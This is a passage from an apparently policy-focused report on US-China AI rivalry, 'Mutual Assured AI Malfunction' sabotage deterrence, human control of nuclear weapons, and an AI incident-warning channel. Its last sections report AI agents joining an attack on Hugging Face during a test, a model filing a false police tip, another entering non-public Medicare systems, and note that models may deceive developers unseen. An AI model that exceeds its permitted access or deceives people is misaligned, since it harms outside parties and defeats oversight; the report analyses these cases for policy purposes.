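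One reader objected that Futerman had made his conclusion true by definition, a circularity that Sears's explanation also risks. Futerman admitted that he had worded this badly and that the definition was slippery, but said that Sears's cases supported the causal claim. Another reader agreed that Aschenbrenner had neglected the alternatives but still thought he was more likely to be right. A third asked what other options remained if neither a pause nor an appeal to humanity had a realistic chance, and suggested that national security officials might at least have some influence over Republicans. Futerman answered that pessimism about one strategy doesn't justify adopting a worse one.

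Events since then have partly supported both sides. As the sceptics expected, no government has paused AI development. But the Trump administration, which often talks about the American lead, has not offered to give up any of it for safety.

### Does racing protect the nation?

Futerman asks governments to put humanity first. Abiri and Rendall's group argue that racing is a mistake even for a government that cares only about its own country. Their argument is more useful to a negotiator because a government can accept it without changing its priorities.

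Abiri examines the "Regulation Sacrifice", his name for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win. The belief holds only if a lead lasts, regulation slows companies down a great deal, and going faster makes the country safer. On the first point, he reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. On the second, he argues that clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty, though much of the research on this concerns environmental regulation. On the third, he expects deregulation to expose the country first to hacking and disinformation, then to biological weapons, and finally to AI that nobody can control.

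Abiri's strongest point against Aschenbrenner is about the lead, because a lead of a few weeks leaves no time for safety work. But a small gap in test scores may still mean a large gap in time or money. It could also widen quickly if AI systems begin to build their own successors. Abiri's argument is therefore stronger against cutting safety rules today than against trying to be first to reach that point.

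Rendall and colleagues list three ways an AI race could hurt the United States. The country could lose the race, provoke a war, or win and then lose control of the AI it had built. War is a risk because a rival that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to strike first. Earlier arms races carried the first two risks, but the third is new and would make victory worthless.

They also doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence, and warn that American talk of a race could start one. In their view, secrecy and technology controls are not yet as strict as they were in the nuclear arms race. Washington has also been inconsistent, letting Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They write that technology companies do much of the lobbying for a race. The evidence about China is more mixed than they suggest, given Zhipu's plans for self-improving AI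 and Chen Yixin's description of military AI as a front in the rivalry between great powers. Still, neither amounts to a plan for lasting dominance, and Chinese leaders have heard an American president describe AI as a contest to be won.

### Sabotage in place of trust

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) treat AI as a matter of national security, as Aschenbrenner does, but conclude that no country will get to keep a decisive lead. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They were responding to proposals like the one a congressional commission made in November 2024 for a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

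The paper's argument starts with a state that is close to building a superintelligence. Its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the AI, which may then kill everyone, or keeps control and can dictate to them. They would therefore sabotage the project before it finishes. Every government can foresee this, so none tries to build a superintelligence. The paper calls this result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

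The table lists forms that sabotage could take, from least to most violent. The last column is this report's assessment of whom each step protects, and the paper does not present it this way.

| Step | What the rival does | Whom it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Spying | Hacks developers' messages and devices | The rival state and its rulers. Humanity gains only if the spies learn of an unsafe project in time. |
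| Covert sabotage | Recruits or blackmails insiders, corrupts training data, slows training | All three, if it only causes delay. Humanity may lose if it damages safeguards too. |
| Open cyberattack | Disables cooling or power at data centres | All three, unless the victim retaliates |
| Physical attack | Bombs data centres or power plants | The rival state and its rulers, at best. Humanity faces a risk of nuclear war. |
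| Wider hostilities | Threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI | Perhaps the rulers, at great risk to everyone |
| Stand-off | Holds back as long as the other side does | All three, from a foreign superintelligence |

Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They say they are describing a situation, not urging anyone to attack, but they also advise states to get better at disabling AI projects by hacking. To keep the stand-off stable, they want governments to build data centres far from cities, accept inspections and spell out how they would escalate. They hope governments could eventually develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and share the benefits.

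A great advantage of this form of deterrence is that it works even on rulers who don't believe AI could cause human extinction. A president who considers runaway AI a hoax, but thinks the country that leads in AI will dominate the others, still has a strong reason to sabotage a Chinese project. This protects humanity as a by-product, but only from projects that a foreign government fears, so a careless project that looked too weak to threaten anyone might go ahead.

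The stand-off also protects existing regimes, elected or not, because neither side can use superintelligence to overthrow the other. It offers nothing to the people those regimes rule. The paper warns that AI surveillance might create an "unshakable totalitarian regime", but a government that used it only on its own citizens would give rivals no reason to attack its data centres.

It may not work as deterrence either. Rendall and colleagues say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a determined project, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late. But the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and might do so again to avoid permanent inferiority.

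Hendrycks and colleagues also worry about that willingness. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a more than 10% chance of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. By contrast, they report that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. Like the Chinese position in 1963, the American slogan, which people who were not dictators also believed, places a political system above the lives of the people under it.

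### What incumbents gain

Abiri thinks the case for deregulation persists because companies want freedom from oversight and politicians want a simple story. Motives are hard to prove, but it's possible to say what American incumbents stand to gain.

The most obvious gain is economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of American growth in the first half of 2025. Some of that money would have gone elsewhere without AI, so the figure overstates how much growth depended on it. But a sharp fall in the value of AI companies would hurt millions of voters through their pensions, and they would probably blame whoever was in office. This gives even a president who owns no shares in these companies a reason to care about their price.

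Donations push in the same direction, though less consistently. In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million, to oppose strict AI laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a group that supports Trump. Anthropic, however, gave $20 million in early 2026 to a group that favours regulation. When several industry leaders called for a slowdown that September, Trump asked why AI bosses would want regulation, according to Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*. The companies disagreed among themselves, but a president who simply did what they asked would have been more receptive. His refusal fits better with a wish for growth and national prestige, or with a sincere belief that the danger is invented.

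Short terms of office matter less with AI than they did with nuclear weapons, when each president could leave most of the risk to successors. If superintelligence arrives within a few years, the president who speeds it up may still be in office when something goes wrong. Short terms still favour policies whose benefits come before their harms, and AI investment raises growth immediately. The Constitution bars Trump from running for president again, but House members face the voters every two years.

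The federal government also has rules on the political content of AI. Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" on the day the Action Plan appeared. The order requires agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to exclude. The plan also called for removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidance on AI risk.

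These rules are much weaker than China's. They cover only the AI that the government buys, and a company doesn't need a licence to offer the public a chatbot that criticizes Trump. But officials of the governing party decide what counts as neutral, and a company that wants federal contracts may find it cheaper to adjust its model for everyone than to maintain a separate one for the government. Both governments have set clearer conditions on what AI says about politics than on whether anyone can control it.

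### Elections, courts and the press

American institutions restrain incumbents in ways that Chinese ones do not. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Its supporters warned that the country would otherwise lose the race to China, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Courts can strike down a president's orders, and they protect critics whom a Chinese court would jail. If a president used AI to stay in office illegally, judges could rule against the president, but they would need officials to obey the ruling.

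Courts are much less help against an accident. A judge can't order a company to stop an experiment merely because it is dangerous, unless there are legal grounds to do so. Journalists can expose safety failures that a Chinese editor would have to ignore, so a serious accident would be harder to hide in the United States. But Rendall and colleagues expect a race to encourage secrecy. If the government moved the most advanced work into a classified project, reporters might know as little about it as they knew about the atomic bomb before Hiroshima.

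A comfortable retirement makes an elected leader less likely to gamble, but it isn't guaranteed. Prosecutors brought four criminal cases against Trump while he was out of office, and whatever their merits, the prospect of prosecution makes defeat more frightening. Elections let politicians such as Sanders campaign for more caution. But they make a president answer only to Americans, and about 96% of the people a runaway AI might kill live in other countries.

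## Human control of weapons: the Lima and Shenzhen understandings

Two American administrations with very different views of AI have announced much the same understanding with China, that people should make the most serious military decisions. This is the only limit on military AI that both an American president and Xi Jinping have endorsed.

### What the presidents agreed

Joe Biden met Xi in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, two months before leaving office. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two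 countries had made such a statement about nuclear weapons. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the Chinese government's summary included the same point.

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" ("SI" is "super intelligence", meaning AI), and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, which requires human involvement before either side launches a major military operation. A drone that picked its own targets during a battle would violate the first version but probably not the second.

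China's account of Shenzhen doesn't mention military decisions. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI risks and keep AI under human control at all times. The only agreed item it named was an action plan for stable relations. Xinhua had reported in September that Xi, in Washington, called for human control of AI, so the phrase isn't evidence of a new commitment.

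Bessent may still be right, since summit summaries leave a lot out and Xi's general phrase could cover weapons. But both governments included the Lima understanding in their official accounts, whereas the Shenzhen one depends on an American official's television remarks. Earlier that month, Bessent had also raised more practical goals, saying the United States would seek a channel for reporting AI risks and an exchange of standards for testing models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

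### What "human control" leaves open

Neither understanding defines its terms, provides for verification or sets a penalty for breaking it. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the Shenzhen understanding will work.

Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and recommends retaliation. The president has a few minutes to decide, and approves. A human has made the decision, but based only on information from the AI. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore institute RSIS, warns that people under pressure may rely too heavily on an AI's recommendations because these can seem more objective than human judgment.

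Britain and France make a broader promise, to keep human control of "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions", and the United States adopted similar language in its 2022 nuclear strategy. The difference matters in cases like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in September 1983 judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Petrov was informing a decision that other people would have made. The British and French formula requires a human to do his job, while the Lima sentence would allow an AI to do it as long as a human gave the final order.

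Verification would be hard even with better definitions. Inspectors can count missiles, but Sullivan (2026) points out in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* that it is much harder to count algorithms or find out everything an algorithm can do. A government could also show inspectors a system that waits for human approval, then change the software after they leave.

### Broader texts and the states that refused them

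The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December, calls for human control and oversight of the whole system for commanding nuclear weapons, including its communications. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies saying that AI will not initiate a decision to use these weapons. The resolution is not binding, and it asks states to report on their safeguards only voluntarily and without compromising national security.

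The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, six nuclear-armed states voted against: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic also voted against. The other three nuclear-armed states, China, India and Pakistan, abstained.

According to RSIS, Russia said it was too early for the General Assembly to discuss the matter before the nuclear states had done so among themselves. The American, British and French governments objected that the text ignored the ways AI might improve nuclear command, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution covered too few of the risks and overlooked differences in how nuclear states run their systems and what they disclose. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that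 the United States also opposed a companion resolution on military AI, saying it risked centralized global control of a critical technology.

The resolution's preamble mentions "the survival of humankind", but neither understanding does. This doesn't show that the nuclear states rejected human survival as an aim, because the phrase comes from a 1978 UN document that they had accepted by consensus, and none of the objections RSIS lists concerns it. They seem to have objected more to the scope of the demand and to other countries making it.

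Other texts have had a similar reception. In February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed a declaration that humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons. They included Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine, but the United States and China declined. In December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to keep their weapons under human control. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted that conference, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

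| Text | What people must control or answer for | Who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | The United States and China |
| UN resolution, December 2025 | The whole nuclear command system | 118 states, none with nuclear weapons |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | AI-powered weapons | 35 states, including Britain and France |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Major military actions, on Bessent's account | The United States. China's account mentions only human control of AI in general. |
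| Nuclear ban treaty conference, December 2026 | Nuclear weapons and their command systems | 75 states, none with nuclear weapons |

### Why this was easy to agree

Someone who cares most about humanity doesn't want a software error to start a nuclear war. Someone who cares most about the nation doesn't want that either, and doesn't want an enemy to hack the nation's missile launch system. A ruler who cares only about staying in power doesn't want anyone or anything else to be able to start a war. In the earlier arithmetic, the pledge slightly lowers *e*, the risk of extinction, and doesn't change the rulers' risk of losing power.

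Both leaders can also keep the pledge of human control without giving up any of their own authority. An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent, and Xi chairs the commission that commands China's armed forces.

For that reason, observers can't tell from the pledge what its signatories wanted to protect. If a government would be 95% likely to sign whether it put humanity, the nation or its own rule first, its signature is no reason to favour any of the three explanations.

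Sullivan objects to calling the Lima understanding low-hanging fruit. It took more than a year to negotiate, he writes, because Chinese officials are sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and because Russia had opposed similar language elsewhere, so China would be publicly departing from Russia's position by agreeing. Sullivan helped negotiate the understanding and has a reason to stress the difficulty, but his account is plausible. It shows that even a pledge that takes no power from a ruler can have diplomatic drawbacks. Those drawbacks reflect China's relations with Russia and the United States, and are little evidence of whether Xi was thinking of humanity or the Party.

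### Perimeter and the fear of a first strike

The Soviet Union built a system that seems to contradict the claim that human control costs rulers nothing. It was called Perimeter, and it entered service in 1985 to make sure that Soviet missiles could retaliate even if an attack had killed the leadership. Most of the public evidence comes from former Soviet officers and officials, including Valery Yarynich, who worked on it, and from David Hoffman's 2009 book *The Dead Hand*. On their account, the leaders could switch the system on in a crisis, and it would then work in four steps:

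1. Sensors looked for the light, shaking and radiation of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.
2. If they found them, the system checked whether it could still reach the high command.
3. If it could not, the authority to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
4. Those officers could fire command rockets, which would fly over the country and radio launch orders to the surviving missiles.

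Soviet planners also considered a version without the officers, but Hoffman reports that they rejected it.

A leader who fears a surprise attack has a reason to want a system that would retaliate even if he were killed. An enemy who knows that retaliation is certain gains less by killing the leadership, so the system makes the leader safer while he is alive. A rule that reserved the decision to retaliate for a living leader would therefore remove some of that protection. Once the leader is dead, though, retaliation can't save him or his regime, and it makes things worse for humanity.

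The Lima sentence doesn't contain that rule. Perimeter would comply with the Lima sentence, since the officers in the bunker were human. Even the automatic version might comply, because a government could argue that the leader made the decision by switching it on.

Perimeter doesn't reveal its builders' aims either. Yarynich argued that it made war less likely, because a leader with an unclear warning could switch it on and wait for proof instead of launching at once. His argument gets some support from the fact that Soviet leaders kept the system secret from the United States, since a secret system could calm them but couldn't deter an enemy. On this view, preparing to launch after their own deaths protected humanity as well as the regime, because it made the leaders less likely to launch in a panic.

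North Korea is a better example of a regime that might give up some human control to protect itself. A law it adopted in 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command of its nuclear forces. "Automatically" may refer to standing orders to officers rather than to a machine. Still, Kim Jong Un has a small arsenal, and South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leaders in a war, so he gains from telling his enemies that killing him won't stop the missiles. Human control was less risky for Biden, because US submarines could retaliate after almost any attack. Xi is in between, with far fewer warheads than the United States but a growing force of mobile missiles and submarines.

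### When human control has a price

A pledge that required governments to give up something useful might distinguish between the three aims, even if one that required no sacrifice can't. Governments had a chance to accept such a pledge in Geneva in the week of the Shenzhen meeting, at talks on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human. Armies value these weapons because they work when the enemy jams their radio links, and because one soldier can use many at once.

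Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. The talks ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that delegates weakened the text through the last night. Russia refused the word "negotiate", and by 3:30 in the morning a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" had also been removed. Løvold works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News also reports that activists blamed both Russia and the United States. Because the forum works by consensus, either country could have blocked a stronger text alone.

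The United States thus resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons in the same week that Bessent announced an agreement on human involvement in military decisions. The two positions are compatible, because a government can require human judgment in its own forces and still refuse a treaty. SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, records that the experts preparing the Geneva talks had also agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use weapons. That does not ensure human control, because a commander can be responsible for a drone without controlling what it does.

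The Geneva talks suggest that governments resist human control of weapons when they might lose a military advantage by accepting it. The talks are weaker evidence of how governments treat human survival, since most autonomous drones don't threaten the species, and they offer little evidence about regime survival. Choices about nuclear command would be better evidence.

| Choice | Humanity first | Nation first | Own rule first |
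|---|---|---|---|
| Let AI launch a retaliatory strike | Refuses | Tempted if a first strike could destroy the arsenal | Tempted if a first strike could kill the leadership |
| Require a second official's consent to use nuclear weapons first | Accepts | Divided, because it prevents rash strikes but may weaken deterrence | Refuses |
| Replace officers who might disobey a launch order with AI | Refuses | Tempted only if it doubts they would retaliate | Welcomes it |

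Replacing the officers would be the most dangerous of these choices to leave to a leader's discretion. The Lima sentence covers the decision but not the people who carry it out, so a leader could keep the pledge while removing everyone able to refuse an order. Removing them would also make it easier for the leader to stage a coup.

Requiring a second official's consent would be the easiest choice for outsiders to observe, because a legislature could write it into public law. Suppose, with invented figures, that leaders who put humanity first would accept this requirement half the time, and leaders who put staying in power first would accept it one time in twenty. Acceptance would then multiply by ten the odds that a leader is the first kind rather than the second. Refusal would be weaker evidence, since a president might sincerely believe that allies depend on the threat of a quick first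 strike. American legislators have repeatedly introduced a bill that would bar a president from using nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and authorized the strike, but Congress has never passed it.

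## Warning a rival about AI accidents

A promise to warn a rival about accidents is harder to honor than a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, because the government that gives the warning has to make the embarrassing admission that something went wrong. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warnings about AI accidents.

### From Beijing to Washington

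Trump and Xi had decided at their Beijing summit in May to resume official talks on AI. American officials were then worried mainly about criminals and terrorists. Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed serious flaws in widely used software, and banks were hurrying to repair their software. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that the two delegations planned to agree on best practices for keeping criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said that he didn't think there would be any talks if China were leading, and that the United States would spread its own practices and values to the world.

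On 20 September, four days before the Washington talks, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). China's state news agency said only that they had discussed issues "relating to AI".

A recent scare may have made the proposal more urgent. 虎嗅网's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, summarizes CNN's 18 September report on the incident. In the spring, during the American war with Iran, an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrote that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had gathered to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless.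 The Pentagon declined to comment, and a Chinese spokesperson claimed to know nothing about it. Neither government has linked this case to the channel, and Bessent and He would have met before the summit anyway.

By 26 September both governments had announced that they would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due in November, and open a channel for AI incidents. They would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

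### Two accounts of one agreement

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical apart from the name of the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House wrote of "super intelligence" and announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese government kept calling it AI, as did its news agency, Xinhua, in *Urgent* (2026). The two governments had agreed to discuss AI in general, though readers could easily think they meant AI far more capable than people.

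Neither text names a particular danger, but officials did in other statements. Xi told Trump that their countries should prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, keep it under human control and make it serve "the progress of humanity", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that in October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for global rules to protect "common security".

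Bessent talked more about the two nations, saying in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, insisted that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in line with Trump's rejection of global controls.

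| | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | Super intelligence | Artificial intelligence |
| Dangers they mention | Criminals and terrorists with powerful models, incidents that affect national security, misunderstandings | Misuse and abuse, AI outside human control |
| Whose interests they mention | The nation's, and sometimes both nations' | Humanity's, and "common security" |
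| Wider rules | No global governance | Global rules, with the United Nations as the main forum |

These remarks don't show that China's leaders want to protect humanity while America's want to protect the nation. Xi's remark about humanity concerned the benefits of AI, and none of these officials mentioned extinction. Chinese leaders also talk about humanity's common future when discussing trade or development, so the phrase is weak evidence of what they fear from AI.

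Wang came closest to mentioning a regime's interests. Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026) reports that, when explaining the results of the visit, he said respect between the two countries includes respecting each other's "choice of social system". In practice this means Americans should not challenge Communist Party rule. Wang was describing the relationship as a whole, not the AI talks specifically, but those talks are part of it.

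Chinese officials may also care less about the channel than American ones do. At a briefing on 28 September, a foreign journalist suggested that the new arrangement reflected the American preference for a narrow focus on safety and warnings. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main forum, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), by the Russian state news service Sputnik. A few days later, China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary in Chinese state media, welcomed the dialogue and listed the growing risks of AI as disinformation, leaks of private data, discrimination and malicious misuse. The list resembles the one in China's chatbot rules, and few of the dangers on it would call for an urgent message to Washington.

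### No agreed threshold

A week after the summit, Bessent still described a notification system as something he would propose, according to Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*. The News International's *U.S. proposes AI emergency alert system with China* (2026) reports that he expected Chinese officials to accept it because they had suddenly realized how dangerous their country's open models could be. That is an American official's view of Chinese thinking, and he had an interest in making the idea sound welcome.

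By 17 November neither government had made public what counts as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese article about the cargo ship points to a dispute over who decides that an incident seriously threatens national security. The country that might be harmed could demand explanations for every cyberattack if it decides, whereas the country where the accident happened can conclude that nothing serious has happened.

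It is also unclear whether the November exchange took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and after returning he described the understanding on military decisions. But AsiaOne's account of his remarks mentions no dialogue session, and by early December neither government seemed to have announced one. Officials may count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen as the November exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

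American and Soviet negotiators were more precise in 1971, when they agreed that each country would immediately notify the other of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. An AI incident is harder to define. Christopher LaRoche, cited in EconoTimes, warns that without shared criteria, one government could mistake the other's technical failure for an attack.

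A channel also needs the other side to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the United States, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs, and the Chinese side refused.

### An accident that crossed the border

Soviet officials were as slow to tell foreign governments about Chernobyl as they were to tell their own citizens. Two days after the explosion of 26 April 1986, a worker set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometres away. Swedish engineers first suspected their own reactor. After they had ruled it out and the wind direction pointed to the Soviet Union, Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked whether there had been an accident. Soviet officials denied knowing of one, hours before their government announced it.

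On 26 September, five months after the explosion, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident opened for signature in Vienna. The Soviet Union, the United States and China signed it. A government that joins must immediately report an accident if radioactive material has escaped, or probably will, and may cross a border in amounts that could affect another country's safety. It must say what happened, where and when.

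The duty thus mainly covers accidents that foreign monitors would probably discover themselves. Governments don't have to report an accident whose fallout stays within their borders, however many people it harms. They may also choose whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons.

Secrecy about an accident doesn't always end when a rival finds out, as an earlier Soviet case shows. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at a plutonium plant in the Urals, and officials moved more than 10,000 people from their homes. Most of the fallout landed inside the Soviet Union, and the government did not admit to the disaster until 1989. American intelligence had heard about it by the early 1960s but also kept quiet.

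The 1986 negotiations are also encouraging because the Soviet government, though humiliated by Chernobyl, agreed within months to a rule that its own behaviour would have violated. Its secrecy had failed within three days and had already harmed it, so it gave up little by promising to report the next such accident.

### SARS and COVID-19

A virus crosses borders as fallout does, but more slowly and less visibly, so officials have longer to hope that it will go away. The first known cases of SARS, a deadly form of pneumonia, appeared in the Chinese province of Guangdong in November 2002. The World Health Organization (WHO) had heard rumours of the outbreak before China's health ministry reported 305 cases to it on 11 February 2003. Ten days later a doctor from Guangdong infected other guests at a Hong Kong hotel, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

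On 3 April the health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said Beijing had only twelve cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to television stations that one army hospital alone had sixty, and foreign journalists published the story. On 20 April the Party dismissed the minister and the mayor of Beijing, and the city's official count rose from 37 to 339.

Governments then adopted stronger rules in 2005. A country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of judging that an outbreak may be an international emergency, and the WHO may also act on unofficial reports. China built a computer system that let hospitals report unusual infections directly to the national authorities.

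Doctors in Wuhan noticed an unfamiliar pneumonia, later named COVID-19, in late December 2019. The city's health commission announced 27 cases on 31 December, a day after its internal notices leaked online. On 3 January police reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues. Several Chinese laboratories had decoded the virus's genome by early January, but the Associated Press later found that officials held it back for more than a week, until a team in Shanghai published it without permission on 11 January.

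On 14 January the head of China's National Health Commission privately told provincial officials that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS, according to documents the Associated Press obtained. The public learned only on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people.

The first notice came within days of doctors raising the alarm, whereas in 2003 it came about three months after the first cases. That is some evidence that the new rules helped. But officials were slower to share the news that mattered most to other countries. Some of this delay came from honest uncertainty, since nobody knew at first how easily the virus spread.

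In both outbreaks, local officials also kept bad news from their superiors. This is a serious problem for a channel between capitals. Xi could sincerely promise to warn Washington about accidents and still not hear of them himself, because an engineer in Hangzhou, or that engineer's boss, has a reason to conceal them from Beijing.

### What the death counts show

Famous failures to warn are a biased sample, because successful warnings attract little attention. Studies of many countries are a better test of whether autocracies conceal more than democracies do.

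Kapoor, Malani and colleagues (2020), in *Authoritarian Governments Appear to Manipulate COVID Data*, looked for signs that official figures were invented. Real daily counts jump around, so they measured how far each country's figures strayed from a seven-day average. The figures from authoritarian governments were suspiciously smooth. The researchers also used Benford's law, which says that in many sets of naturally growing numbers, about 30% begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9. Death counts from democracies fitted this pattern better than those from authoritarian governments. Such tests can suggest that somebody has altered the numbers, but they can't show how many deaths are missing, and unusual reporting schedules may also produce odd patterns.

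In *Tracking Excess Mortality Across Countries During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Karlinsky and Kobak (2021) estimated how many deaths the official COVID-19 counts missed. For 103 countries and territories, they used figures from 2015 to 2019 to predict how many people would have died without the pandemic, and subtracted this from the number who did die. They then divided the excess by the official number of COVID-19 deaths. A ratio near one means that the official count was roughly right. The ratio was about 100 in Tajikistan, 50 in Nicaragua, 30 in Uzbekistan and 14 in Belarus, none of which was a democracy.

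Karlinsky and Kobak were not testing the effect of regime type, and a high ratio may reflect a shortage of tests as well as dishonesty. They could study only countries that publish total deaths, which excluded China, India and perhaps the most secretive governments. India has an elected government, yet the WHO later estimated 4.7 million excess deaths there in 2020 and 2021, about ten times the official count of COVID-19 deaths. Indian officials disputed the WHO's method. Autocracies probably conceal more on average, but governments of the same type differ widely.

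### Democracies and companies also delay

Elected governments have their own reasons to hide accidents. After a fire at the Windscale reactor in October 1957, the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, suppressed the full report of the inquiry because he was seeking nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared that the findings would make Americans doubt British competence. The public could not read the report until 1988, although people knew about the fire itself because officials had to stop sales of local milk.

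The false report about the cargo ship is a more recent example. It nearly led to an armed confrontation with China, so any sensible definition of an AI incident would surely include it. Yet the public learned about it from four unnamed sources who spoke to CNN, not from the Pentagon. If the Chinese spokesperson was being truthful, the United States had not told China either. An American president has reason to stay silent about such a mistake, because disclosing it would embarrass the armed forces and give China grounds for complaint.

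A government can pass on only what it knows, so its warnings also depend on what companies disclose. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The next month METR, an independent evaluator, published an investigation that found about 700 agents had joined the attack. This disclosure was fairly quick and detailed, but it was difficult for OpenAI to keep the matter private because the agents had attacked another company.

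Other cases took longer. In July, according to Fortune, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders. The incident took two months to detect and report, a delay the police called "unacceptable". OpenAI has also said that in June one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service, though the company found no evidence that the model had opened individual patients' records.

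All three cases involved computers that did not belong to the model's developer. When a model deceives its developers inside a laboratory, there is no outside victim to complain, so the published cases do not show how often this happens. Whatever its merits, California's November lawsuit against OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face may also make other companies less candid about accidents.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both American. That doesn't mean Chinese models behave better, since Chinese companies may run fewer such tests or publish less about them.

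Democracies still have an advantage because more people can reveal an accident without the leader's permission. CNN could publish the story about the ship, and California could sue. China also had people willing to speak out, such as Jiang and Li, but they took a much greater personal risk.

### What a government would report

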